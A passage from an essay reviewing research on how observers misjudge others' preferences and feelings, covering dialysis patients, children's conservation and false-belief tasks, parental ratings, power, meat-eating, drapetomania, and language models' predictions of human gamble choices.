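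Observers' preferences are also adapted to their circumstances. A doctor who dreads using a wheelchair formed that preference over a lifetime of walking, in buildings designed for people who walk. The doctor is like the sows that preferred concrete because they had never lived on anything else. If adaptation were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to ignore the doctor's as well as the patient's.

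### A village without clean water and a patient on dialysis

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't think they were malnourished or that their surroundings were unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about both, they became much less content and began demanding clean water from local officials.

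It seems right to discount what these women originally said about their health. Malnutrition and contaminated water do harm that doctors can measure without deciding what makes a life good. The women didn't know what the dirty water was doing to them, so they hadn't weighed clean water against something else and turned it down. When they found out, they rejected their earlier view.

A doctor who hears a dialysis patient say that she is usually in a good mood might think she has just lowered her expectations, and still believe that life on dialysis is miserable. But the patient was probably healthy for years, so unlike the doctor, she has experienced both health and dialysis. Repeated measurements support her report, and healthy people who made the same forecast as the doctor were badly wrong. The doctor would be rejecting good evidence in favor of a guess that it contradicts.

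However, the patient's good mood doesn't show that she would turn down a healthy kidney. The patients in the study expected to be happier without the disease. *Disability, discrimination and death* similarly distinguishes whether life in a wheelchair is worth living from whether it is generally better to be able to walk, and someone can answer yes to both.

### Looking for a neutral rule

An observer needs a way to tell these cases apart that doesn't depend on their own opinion of the target's life. They could trust whoever has experienced both alternatives. That rule favours the dialysis patient over her doctor, but it doesn't help with people who have been disabled from birth. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that these adults rated their lives more highly than the people who answered on their behalf. It suggests that the adults may have had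 too few experiences to compare with, or that their caregivers may have been judging those lives against their own. Neither group has lived the other's life, so the rule can't be used to decide between these explanations.

Another approach is to offer the missing option or information and see whether the preference changes, as it did in Nussbaum's village. This is a choice test, so it has the usual problem that the observer decides what to offer. A persuasive visitor could also make people discontented with something that does them no harm. The test is fairer if the information is accurate and people can also hear from others who tried the alternative and went back.

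A third rule is to apply every reason for doubt to both sides. Observers who discount a report because the speaker has known only one way of life must also discount their own forecast if the same is true of them. Observers who think the speaker has lowered her hopes to fit her circumstances should ask how their own circumstances have raised their hopes. In the dialysis case, this rule gives a reason to doubt the doctor's judgment. In the village, the observers could also be wrong about how the women felt, but their claim about the water rests on measurement.

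This rule is neutral about which life is better, but it assumes that more experience and information improve judgement. Some people reject that assumption. A monk may refuse to try a life of luxury because he thinks it would corrupt him, and he isn't obviously mistaken.

Even together, the rules often give no answer. *Livelihoods, well-being, and decision-making among women in the Mid-Himalayan region of Uttarakhand* (2026) found that 83% of 580 women were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, although they had very little economic autonomy. Nearly 97% also said their health was the same as usual or better, but according to the paper, they may have come to see a physically exhausting routine as usual. The women may be content without money of their own, or may never have had a realistic chance to want it. Offering them a way to earn and control an income, which they could refuse,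 would provide evidence of which is true. An observer can make the offer without first deciding whether their satisfaction is genuine, and shouldn't use that satisfaction as a reason to offer nothing, as people do when they believe the poor are hardened to hardship.

Nobody can test whether a locked-in patient would take her old body back, so a doctor has only her report and other people's forecasts. Healthy people's forecasts have been poor where researchers have been able to check them.

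## Adults reading children

Adults have misjudged both what children understand and how they feel, even though every adult was once a child. Few people remember being five well enough for the experience to help much, so having been a child is a weak reason to trust an adult's view of a child over the child's own.

### The counters and the naughty teddy

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two matching rows of counters and asked whether the rows had the same number. Once a child agreed, he spread one row out and asked again. According to a teaching handout from ShortCutsTV (2011), children below 7 or 8 often said that the longer row now had more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand conservation, the principle that a quantity stays the same unless someone adds to it or takes from it.

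In the mid-1970s, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested whether the adult's behaviour caused some of these mistakes. They gave 80 nursery children two versions of the task. In the standard version, the experimenter said "Now watch" and lengthened a row. In the other, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped from its box and messed up the row while the experimenter acted alarmed. In both versions, the experimenter then repeated the question. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality*, a thesis reviewing this research, reports that 54 of the 80 children said the rows were still equal after the teddy's accident, but only 33 did after the deliberate change. Across four tasks, including some on length and unequal rows, children were right 71.9% of the time with the teddy and 33.7% without it.

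Each child did both versions, and the order mattered:

| Equal rows of counters | Right in the teddy version | Right in the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Children who did this version first | 32 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Children who did this version second | 22 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The first row is the cleaner comparison, because these children had no earlier version to influence them. It shows a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 26 in the combined figures.

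McGarrigle and Donaldson proposed that children work out what an adult means partly from what the adult does. An adult who has just stretched a row seems to want to talk about its length. Repeating the question may add to the confusion, since an adult who asks the same thing twice in a minute often wants a different answer. JoVE, which publishes a video demonstration of the task, includes this among the criticisms of Piaget's method. The experimenter also asked twice in the teddy version, but there the accident gave a reason to check. In 1974, Rose and Blank tested the effect of repetition by asking only after the change, and six-year-olds made fewer mistakes.

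If these explanations are right, the observer caused some of the wrong answers, as with the dog's guilty look, and those answers are poor evidence about the child's grasp of number.

### How much the test was hiding

Most repetitions of the teddy experiment found a difference in the same direction, though its size varied. Light, Buckingham and Robbins (1979) asked 60 children about length, and about 30% of the answers were correct with the teddy and 17.5% without it. They also noticed a weakness in the method, since the children plainly knew an adult was working the teddy.

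So they designed a more convincing accident. Two children were about to race each other to place pasta shells on a grid, and had agreed that they had equal amounts. The experimenter then pretended to notice that one container had a sharp, chipped edge, and poured its shells into a wider one. The chipped edge gave the adult a reason to move the shells, and the need for a fair race gave a reason to ask whether the amounts were still the same. 70% of the children said they were the same, compared with 5% in the standard version.

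Researchers have since disagreed about what a right answer shows. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie (1983) found that 80% of 128 children answered correctly after an accident and 34% after a deliberate change. But when the researchers also required a reason that Piaget would have accepted, such as that nobody had added or removed anything, the 80% fell to 25%, about the same as for the deliberate change.

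That requirement may be too strict, since a child can know that the number hasn't changed without being able to explain why. But counting every "same" as understanding may credit children with too much. In another study, children often put the scattered counters back into pairs. They were checking that the rows matched, which is easier than knowing that they must still match. A child who ignored what the teddy did would also say "same". One way to detect this would be to have the teddy take a counter away and see whether the child still says "same".

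About two-thirds of the children in the 1979 length experiment failed both versions, so the adult's behaviour doesn't explain every failure. Piaget's test missed something many children could do, but that ability probably wasn't the full understanding he was looking for. The thesis recommends judging a child by several related tasks instead of treating one as decisive.

### Parents' ratings of worry and happiness

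Parents know their children far better than an experimenter does, but they also misjudge them. In a 2012 study of more than 500 children aged 4 to 11 by Kristin Lagattuta, Liat Sayfan and Christi Bamford, parents consistently rated their children as less worried and more optimistic than the children rated themselves. UC Davis' *Parents look on the bright side of kids' worries* reports that psychologists had often relied on adults' impressions because many thought children under seven couldn't report their feelings accurately. The families were middle-class Americans, as the British Psychological Society points out, so parents elsewhere may differ.

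The parents' own emotions were also related to their ratings, which suggests that they projected their feelings onto their children. López-Pérez and Wilson (2015), in *Parent-children discrepancies in the assessment of children's and adolescents' happiness*, looked for the same effect in Spain. They surveyed 172 children aged 10 or 11, 185 adolescents aged 15 or 16, and their parents, who were nearly all mothers. The parents rated their own happiness six months after rating their children's.

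| Average happiness, from 0 to 10 | Ages 10–11 | Ages 15–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Child's own rating | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Parent's rating of the child | 9.30 | 5.57 |
| Parent's rating of themselves | 8.85 | 6.28 |

Parents overestimated the younger children's happiness and underestimated the adolescents'. Their ratings were almost unrelated to their own children's ratings but correlated with the parents' own happiness, at 0.25 for the younger group and 0.32 for the older.

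Unlike the studies of surrogates, this one has all the measurements needed to test whether parents project too much. Parents' happiness was almost uncorrelated with their children's, so by the formula for surrogates, parents should have given their own happiness almost no weight when estimating their children's. They seem to have given it more, although parents who tend to give high ratings would produce the same correlation between their ratings of themselves and of their children.

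López-Pérez and Wilson attribute the discrepancies to parents using their own happiness as an anchor, but their figures suggest this explains only a small part of them. Among parents of adolescents, being one point happier was associated with rating the child about 0.18 points happier. These parents were 2.57 points less happy than the parents of younger children, which at that rate would lower their ratings by about half a point, but their ratings were 3.73 points lower. The six-month delay probably weakened the association, but it would have to be about eight times as strong to explain the whole difference. López-Pérez and Wilson also raise the possibility that parents expect teenagers to be moody, which would be a mistaken belief about teenagers rather than projection.

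### What parents don't know

A parent and child, like a healthy person and a dialysis patient, can also disagree because they use the rating scale differently. In *The Accuracy and Malleability of Parental Beliefs about Child Socio-Emotional Health*, Bousselin, Brocas and colleagues (2026) separated this from ignorance by asking parents in Luxembourg to rate their child's difficulties, and then to answer the same questionnaire as they thought the child would. A parent who differed from the child only in standards would predict the child's answers correctly.

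On a scale from 0 to 40, children in the main comparison group rated themselves 9.85 on average. Their parents rated them 7.81 and predicted that the children would say 8.41. Parents therefore foresaw part of the 2.05-point gap, but their prediction was still 1.44 points too low. Bousselin and colleagues conclude that about 70% of the gap comes from parents not knowing how their children feel. This assumes that parents know, on average, whether their child tends to exaggerate or play things down. If they don't, some of that 70% comes from how children use the scale.

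In British and Australian surveys, parents also reported fewer difficulties than their children did. This fits Lagattuta's results better than it fits the Spanish finding that parents take too gloomy a view of adolescents, though having few difficulties is not the same as being happy.

The gap was larger for children who reported more distress. This is what we would expect if parents had poor information and sensibly guessed close to the average, since they would then underestimate distress most in the most distressed children. But random error in the children's own answers would also produce this pattern, because some of the highest scores would be too high by chance.

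Knowing about the bias didn't help much. Parents who correctly believed that parents in general take too rosy a view were less accurate about their own child. Telling a random half of the parents about the typical gap had no clear effect on average, and those who changed their ratings in response were mainly parents who already thought parents and children tend to disagree.

### Is the child's answer the right standard?

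All these studies treat a difference between the parent's report and the child's as the parent's error, but the child could be wrong. A 1987 review by Achenbach and colleagues found only low to moderate agreement between children and the adults who reported on them, which doesn't show who was right. Bousselin and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which parents' ratings identified clinical diagnoses better than children's did. That is some evidence for the parents, but clinicians often learn about a child's problems from the parents.

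Young children's reports are also easy to distort. In Leichtman and Ceci's *The effects of stereotypes and suggestions on preschoolers' reports* (1995), 176 children aged 3 to 6 met a stranger, and interviewers then questioned them repeatedly. After ten weeks, children who had heard no suggestive questions gave accurate accounts. When interviewers had suggested that the man misbehaved, many children described misdeeds that never happened, especially if they had also heard about his character beforehand. Adults can still learn from asking children, but their questions should be neutral. The experiment tested memories of an event, and a child may be more reliable about her own feelings, such as whether she is scared of the dark.

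Outside observers and instruments can sometimes show whether adults are reading children correctly. López-Pérez and Wilson cite a 2012 study by Durbin and Wilson in which mothers rated their children as happier during laboratory games than trained coders or other adults did. Wrist monitors that record movement have shown that parents overestimate their children's sleep, by an average of 113 minutes a night in one study of 3-to-10-year-olds. Children's own reports also disagree with the monitors. No monitor records worry, so a child's answer to a neutral question is probably the best single source on private feelings, and parents and teachers can help to check it.

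### The curse of knowledge

Parents make some mistakes because they know too little about their child, but an observer can also misread someone by knowing more than that person does. In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a toy away and leave. Anne then moves the toy, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Young children often name the toy's new location, although Sally didn't see Anne move it.

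Susan Birch and Paul Bloom thought adults might make a milder version of this mistake. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), they told college students that a girl called Vicki had put her violin in a blue container and gone out. Her sister then moved the violin to another container and rearranged the containers, leaving a red one where the blue one had been. The students estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

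The red container stood where Vicki had left the violin. Students who knew only that the violin had been moved gave a 23% chance that she would look there. Those who knew it was in the red container gave 34%, although Vicki knew no more in that case. Students who knew it was in a purple container, which stood elsewhere, showed no significant bias towards purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge misleads them when there is a plausible reason for the other person to act as if they shared it, such as Vicki returning to the same spot.

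The effect was much smaller in later experiments. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven experiments with about 3,000 people in all. The pooled estimate was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In two of the experiments, people who knew the violin was in the *purple* container also gave red a higher chance than people who didn't know where it was. The curse of knowledge can't easily explain that, so the task may also be measuring something else.

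*Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'* (Abutto, 2023) analysed data from 374 people and reported figures of 24.0% and 20.5% for the red container, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Combining these data with the original study and two earlier student replications gave a difference of about 5 percentage points, so the bias in this task is probably real but small.

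Children seem to have more trouble than adults setting aside what they know. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that younger children pass a false-belief test as often as older ones when they don't have to do this. So the Sally-Anne false-belief test, like Piaget's tests, may make young children look less able than they are.

Besides the violin task, Tullis and Feder (2022) describe a wider body of research in which people's own knowledge biases their estimates of what others know. According to *Political polarization*, doctors overestimate how much medicine their patients know. A doctor could therefore misread a patient's preference by taking a refusal as an informed choice when the patient has misunderstood the treatment.

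### Crackers and broccoli

To avoid projecting, an observer must first understand that someone else can like what the observer dislikes. Children seem to learn this in their second year. *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997) tested 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child had a bowl of crackers, the expected favorite, and a bowl of raw broccoli. The experimenter tasted both, showing delight at one and disgust at the other. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some.

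For half the children, the experimenter liked the crackers too. A child who projected their own taste onto her would give her the right food, so this condition couldn't show whether the child understood her preference. The other half saw her enjoy the broccoli. The 14-month-olds gave her whichever food they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds gave her what she had enjoyed, even when they preferred the other food.

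Researchers disagree about how much the older children understood. *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois and Yott, 2018) found that infants performed unevenly across different tests of understanding minds, so success with broccoli may not reflect a general ability. Rakoczy (2010) describes a view on which children under four don't yet see desires as belonging to a point of view. They could hand over the broccoli because they have learned that broccoli is good for *her*, which doesn't conflict with crackers being good for *them*.

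Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) give an example where that shortcut fails. Two people are deciding what a cat should eat, and one wants it to have the cracker while the other wants it to have the broccoli. The cat's eating the cracker can't be both simply good and simply not good, so a child has to understand that each person wants something different for the same cat. Adults face this harder kind of case when they judge what a child wants for herself while also wanting something for her. A father who hopes his daughter will enjoy the piano has to keep his hope separate from his estimate of whether she does.

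### What children can do and what they want

The studies of parents concern children's feelings, which are closer to their preferences than the abilities tested in the conservation experiments. Adults make different mistakes about ability and feelings. Piaget's test made children look less able than they were, but UC Davis notes that parents often overestimate how well their children will do on math or language tests. A parent who judges a child's arithmetic correctly may still not know what the child worries about.

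An adult who misjudges what a child can do may also misjudge what she wants. Suppose a four-year-old chooses a long row of five sweets over a short row of six. An adult who assumes she can tell which row has more will conclude that she wants fewer sweets, or that she likes them spread out. But she may want as many sweets as possible and wrongly think the longer row has more. In that case the adult's error is over-attribution of rationality, and watching her make the same choice ten times would only strengthen the adult's conclusion.

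An adult can also make the opposite mistake and assume the child can't compare the rows when she can. Perhaps the long row has the only red sweet, and she would happily give up one sweet to get it. An adult who thinks she is confused will "correct" her choice and give her the row she didn't want. To tell these cases apart, the adult could ask her which row has more before she chooses, or pair up the sweets from the two rows and let her choose again.

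## Observers who hold power or gain from the error

An adult who gives a child the wrong row of sweets gains nothing from the mistake, but some observers have power over the target and also benefit from misreading it. A farmer who decides that hens don't mind wire floors saves the cost of litter, and a surgeon in 1980 who believed that newborns felt no pain could operate with an easier conscience. Either the power or the benefit could explain these errors, and psychologists have mostly studied the two separately.

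### The letter E

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. People who think only of their own viewpoint tend to draw the E so that it looks right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. Of the students who wrote about having power, 33% drew it this way, compared with 12% of the others.

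The task shows whether people consider another viewpoint without a prompt, but not whether they would misjudge that viewpoint if asked. In another experiment in the paper, which tested this, 42 students imagined having a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew that this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to know. Students who had written about having power thought the friend would find the message less sincere than the other students did. They seemed to allow less for the friend's ignorance, which would be a stronger curse of knowledge.

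Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated this experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 North American universities.

| How sincere the friend would find the email (average rating) | Remembered having power | Remembered being under someone's power |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 42 people | 3.74 | 4.84 |
| Repetition, 2,969 people | 3.75 | 3.80 |

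The difference fell from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero even in a sample this large. The average for the powerful group hardly changed, but the powerless group no longer made extra allowance for the friend's ignorance. People who wrote longer essays didn't show a larger effect, which is some evidence against the objection that writing a short essay doesn't make a student feel powerful. Ebersole and colleagues had also consulted the original researchers about the design.

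The forehead task has not replicated much better. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated it in person and adapted it for American and British participants online. Only the American sample showed a difference in the predicted direction. The original percentages imply that the odds of drawing a self-centred E were about 3.6 times as high after remembering having power. The combined odds ratio in the new samples was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), which is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original.

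Spending a few minutes remembering a time when they had power therefore probably has little effect on people's ability to take another viewpoint. This is weaker evidence about how power affects a prison governor who has held it over inmates for twenty years.

### More than 90 studies of power and accuracy

*Nonverbal Communication and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations* (Hall, Latu and colleagues, 2013) summarises a meta-analysis of more than 90 studies. Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu published the full analysis in 2015. It covered people with high rank, high social class or dominant personalities, and people whom experimenters had put in charge. Neither the powerful nor the powerless had a clear overall advantage in reading other people.

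Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013), in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, give an average correlation of 0.07 from an earlier version of the analysis, with more powerful people slightly more accurate. The correlation is so small that, if power and accuracy both followed a bell curve, only about 52% of people with above-average power would have above-average accuracy. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average may describe few real situations.

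The results varied partly with the kind of power and what was measured. People of higher social class did better on standard tests, in which people judge recorded faces or voices. People whom experimenters had given a higher position remembered more of what others had said. People with dominant personalities were more accurate if their dominance was responsible and empathic, and less accurate if it was egoistic or aggressive.

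Accuracy in a live conversation depends on how clearly one person communicates as well as how well the other understands. In a 1968 study by Alkire and colleagues, members of a college sorority and students hoping to join it described shapes to each other. The members understood the hopefuls better than the hopefuls understood them. But outsiders who listened to the recordings found the members' descriptions less clear, so the hopefuls may have listened just as well. In 2006, Hall and others found that superiors read their subordinates less accurately than their subordinates read them. They traced the difference to subordinates sending more ambiguous signals, so the result is weaker support for Galinsky's view than it first appears.

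Psychologists who test whether power dulls perception need to correct for unclear signals, but those signals still leave the boss with the wrong idea of what the employee feels. If employees hide their annoyance from whoever sets their pay, promoting a more perceptive boss may not help much. As with scolded dogs, the observer's position changes the behaviour that the observer has to interpret.

Research on social class is also inconsistent. Kraus, Côté and Keltner (2010), in *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy*, found in three studies that lower-class people read emotions more accurately. But Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy*, found the opposite in the Czech Republic and then across 12 cultural groups. Neither result bears directly on power over a particular person, because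 a rich person looking at a stranger's photograph has no control over that stranger.

### Why power could work in either direction

The psychologist Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that powerful people pay less attention to others because they have less need to. An employee learns to read her boss's mood because her prospects depend on it, while the boss can manage without knowing hers. The boss may also have too many subordinates to think about each one.

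People who don't attend to individuals have to judge them some other way, most obviously by stereotype. *Power and lie detection* describes research in which powerful people focused on information that fitted their stereotypes and looked for less informative evidence about others. They also became more confident as their judgements became less accurate. The paper notes that some of this evidence is disputed. If this account is right, power should reduce accuracy most when the person being judged is unusual for their group, because a stereotype is a reasonable guess about a typical member.

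Others think power brings responsibility. A leader whose followers depend on her, and who needs their respect to stay in charge, has good reason to notice how they feel. In experiments by Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009), people in the powerful role read emotions better, and feeling proud and respected seemed to explain part of the difference. One of these experiments used Galinsky's method of having people recall an experience of power, and the same test of recognising emotions. Power improved people's scores, whereas Galinsky had found that it made people worse at the test.

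Their experiments also included a neutral group, which most studies lack. Its accuracy was closer to that of the powerless group, so power seems to have raised accuracy there. In another experiment, they encouraged some powerful participants to think empathically and others egoistically, and the empathic ones were more accurate. This fits the finding about dominant personalities and suggests that powerful people's goals affect their accuracy more than their power does.

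Causation could also run the other way, because people who understand others may be more likely to get promoted. That can't explain the results of experiments that assign power at random, but it could explain why managers or leaders outperform other people on a test.

Nearly all of these studies measured whether people could identify an emotion. A manager might see that an employee is unhappy and still not know whether she wants more money or fewer meetings. So the evidence doesn't show that power in general makes people misread preferences, and hardly any of it tests this directly.

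### How a gain could bend a belief

An observer makes a self-serving inference when they come to believe something because the belief benefits them. Having power over someone is not enough. A factory owner who would lose money from shorter hours, and for that reason comes to believe that his workers don't want them, is making a self-serving inference. If he knows they want shorter hours and says they don't, he is lying.

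This can happen without the observer ignoring any evidence. Suppose a farmer checks his hens for pain. He accepts a result of "no pain" immediately, but when the result is "pain" he repeats the check and goes by the second result. He is as strict as the doctor who diagnosed pain in a baby only when both signs were present. With the same figures, he will miss pain in 18 of 100 hens and wrongly see it in 2. Checking each hen once would give 10 mistakes of each kind.

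He makes 20 mistakes either way, but 18 of them now save him the cost of treatment. Each decision to check again would look careful, since double-checking before an expensive treatment is usually sensible. A study that only counted his correct answers would miss this bias. Much of the research on power has the same weakness, because it measures how often people are right but not whether their errors benefit them.

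### Eating an animal and judging its mind

Most people who eat meat also dislike hurting animals, and they would feel less conflict if animals couldn't suffer much. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked them about a cow. Those who ate beef thought the cow deserved less moral concern.

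Eating beef affected people's view of the cow's mind only indirectly. It lowered the moral status they gave the cow, and people who gave the cow a lower status also credited it with less ability to suffer. The experimenters controlled who ate beef, but the link between moral status and perceived ability to suffer is only a correlation. People who already thought that cows feel little would also have given them a lower status. The experiment is therefore better evidence that eating beef changes how much people care about a cow than that it changes what they think the cow feels.

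*Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), by Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, reports three more studies. The first found that the more suitable for eating people consider an animal, the less mind they credit it with. This alone doesn't establish a motive, since people might choose to eat animals they already believe have less mind. In the second, meat eaters credited a food animal with less mind after being reminded that it would suffer in meat production.

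The third study varied what participants stood to gain by having them write about how meat is produced while expecting to eat either meat or fruit shortly afterwards. Those who expected meat rated the animal's mental capacities lower. Lower ratings were also associated with less discomfort, as one would expect if the belief served to reduce it.

Both groups had been thinking about meat, which matters because calling an animal food can be enough to change how people see it. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told people about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer, although presumably few of them expected to eat one. The beef in the 2010 experiment might have had its effect in the same way, by making people think of cows as food. The effect of expecting to eat meat is harder to explain that way, though people about to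 eat meat may be more conscious of the animal as food.

These experiments are small and measure opinions over a few minutes, and some participants may have reported what felt comfortable to say rather than what they believed. They also measure beliefs about an animal's ability to feel, not about its preferences. But an observer who thinks a cow feels little has less reason to find out what the cow wants.

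### The belief that hardship toughens people

Cheek and Shafir describe a similar belief about poor people in *The thick skin bias in judgments about people in poverty* (2020). They asked people how much bad experiences would hurt someone described as either rich or poor. People thought the same event would hurt the poor person less, apparently because they believed hardship had toughened that person.

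Hardship can easily hurt poor people more than rich people, not less. A poor worker may lose her job when her car breaks down, while a rich one takes a taxi. The belief that poor people are hurt less is convenient for anyone who would otherwise have to pay for help, and that may be why people hold it. Cheek and Shafir showed that people hold the belief, but they didn't test this explanation, because they varied the target's wealth and not what the observer would gain from thinking the target tough.

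Related research gives some reason to doubt that self-interest fully explains the error. *Racial bias in perceptions of others' pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that white Americans assumed that black people feel less pain than white people do. Black Americans assumed this too, although they may get too little pain relief as a result. The belief seemed to depend more on ideas about status and hardship than on race itself. People may have learned it from others, or from sayings such as "what doesn't kill you makes you stronger". Self-interest could still help to explain why a society keeps repeating the idea.

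Schroeder and Epley (2020) found an error that requires even less motive. *Demeaning* distinguishes physical needs, such as food and sleep, from psychological ones, such as autonomy and a sense of meaning. Relative to physical needs, people thought psychological needs mattered less to others than to themselves. The difference was larger for drug addicts and chimpanzees than for close friends, but it also appeared when people judged their peers, whom they had no obvious reason to belittle.

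Schroeder and Epley attribute this to the fact that we experience our own wish for meaning directly but have to infer other people's. Hunger is easier to observe from outside. Limited evidence can therefore lead even people who are trying to help to underestimate psychological needs. Donors rated these needs as less important to homeless people than homeless people themselves did. A charity run on the donors' assumptions might provide good meals and a bed but set rules about when to sleep and whom to see, and its staff might not understand why people stayed away.

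### Drapetomania

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, published a report on what he considered the diseases of black people. One was drapetomania, from the Greek for "runaway" and "madness", which he said caused slaves to flee. Cartwright believed that black people were naturally submissive and that a slave whose master treated him properly would not want to leave. He advised masters to be kind but never to treat slaves as equals. If slaves became sulky and dissatisfied for no reason he recognized, he recommended whipping them to prevent them from running away.

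A slave who ran away risked dogs, flogging and being sold away from his family. Dawkins judged how much hens wanted litter by what they would give up to reach it, and by that measure the fugitive's preference for freedom was extremely strong. Cartwright avoided this conclusion by treating the escape as a symptom of illness. In terms of the noisy-choice rule, he assumed that a slave's behaviour reflected his preferences only while the slave stayed.

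No amount of such behaviour could have corrected Cartwright, because he took a slave who stayed to be content and one who fled to be ill. An observer is sometimes right to discount a choice, as when a delirious patient pulls out a drip. But the doctor has signs of delirium apart from the patient's refusal of treatment, whereas Cartwright's main evidence of the disease was the escape it was supposed to explain.

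The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who travelled through the South in the 1850s, saw the problem at the time. He pointed out mockingly that white indentured servants had often run away too, so perhaps the disease had come from Europe. His joke contains a useful test, which is to apply the same explanation to people whose subjection doesn't benefit the observer. Few Southern doctors would have diagnosed the disease in a white apprentice who left a cruel master.

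Drapetomania is the clearest historical example of a profitable misreading, but it is poor evidence of how such misreadings arise, because we can't separate the possible causes from a single case. Cartwright may have sincerely believed in the disease because the belief served his interests, or he may have known better and written propaganda. He had also grown up in a society that taught white people to believe such things, whether or not they owned slaves.

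### Separating motive from ignorance

To find out whether a gain causes an error, researchers have to give the gain to some observers and not others, and show both groups the same evidence. Among the experiments on animals, the study of people expecting meat or fruit comes closest to this. The research on poverty and psychological needs varies who is being judged, not what the observer gains. In the historical cases, all the observers already had the motive.

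An experiment on lawsuits does this more cleanly. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the case file from a lawsuit over a road accident. One person played the injured party and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge would award, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the others learned them afterwards.

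Of the pairs who knew their roles while reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the pairs who didn't. The first group's guesses about the judge were also further apart. People seem to have interpreted the file in their own favour as they read it. Neither ignorance nor bluffing can explain the difference, because by the time they negotiated, everyone had the same information, the same kind of stake and equal reason to bluff.

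Nobody seems to have run this experiment on judgements of a weaker party's preferences, but it would be easy to adapt. Observers could watch films of hens choosing between litter and extra space. Half would learn before watching, and half afterwards, that they would earn more if the hens went without litter. All would then predict the hens' next choices and be rewarded for accuracy. If those told beforehand underestimated the hens' interest in litter more than those told afterwards, the motive would have distorted how they saw the evidence. The same design would suit an AI system if training had given it something like a stake in the answer.

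If both groups were equally wrong, better information about hens would probably be enough to correct them. Information may help less when an observer has a motive for the error. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, told people that an animal was more or less intelligent. This changed the moral standing people gave to tapirs and to an invented animal, but not to pigs. Perhaps people already had firmer opinions about pigs, which new facts would change less. In a further study, though, people predicted that learning about pigs' intelligence would make others care more about them, but their own concern stayed low when they learned about it.

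A motive can also keep observers ignorant. In *Unpalatable truths* (2022), Leach and colleagues found that people more committed to eating meat were keener to avoid information about the minds of food animals. Such an observer may not know what the target feels, so a test for lying would not reveal the motive. To detect it, a researcher would have to offer the information and see who declines it.

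## Language models predicting what people choose

A language model can make systematic errors when predicting which of two bets a stranger will take, even though it gains nothing from them. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested whether five models then in wide use (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3) overestimate how rational people are. They tested forward predictions by asking the models what someone would choose, and inverse inferences by asking what a choice revealed about someone's preferences.

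### Predicting which bet people take

The human data came from choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems in which people choose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback.

They compared the answers with a simple standard of rationality, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the average it would pay over many plays. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so it beats a certain $4, though many people would take the $4. People tend to avoid risk when they have a good chance of winning something, but they like gambles that offer a small chance of a prize. Both tendencies reverse for losses.

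| Predictions after step-by-step reasoning | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Always predicting the higher expected value | 1 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but they took it less often than that. Four of the five models still predicted people's choices better than the expected-value rule does, so they had captured something about people that the rule leaves out.

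When the models answered without reasoning first, their predictions were less rational but no closer to people's choices. The correlation of GPT-4o's predictions with expected value fell to 0.28, and their correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which people are roughly rational most of the time and otherwise ignore the probabilities completely.

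The test's design may make the models look worse than they are. After reasoning, a model gave the same answer every time, so it in effect predicted that everyone would choose the same gamble. If 60% of people choose A, predicting A for everyone is wrong about the other 40%. When Liu and colleagues asked for percentages instead, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.85 and its average squared error fell from 0.16 to 0.13, but its correlation with people's choices didn't improve.

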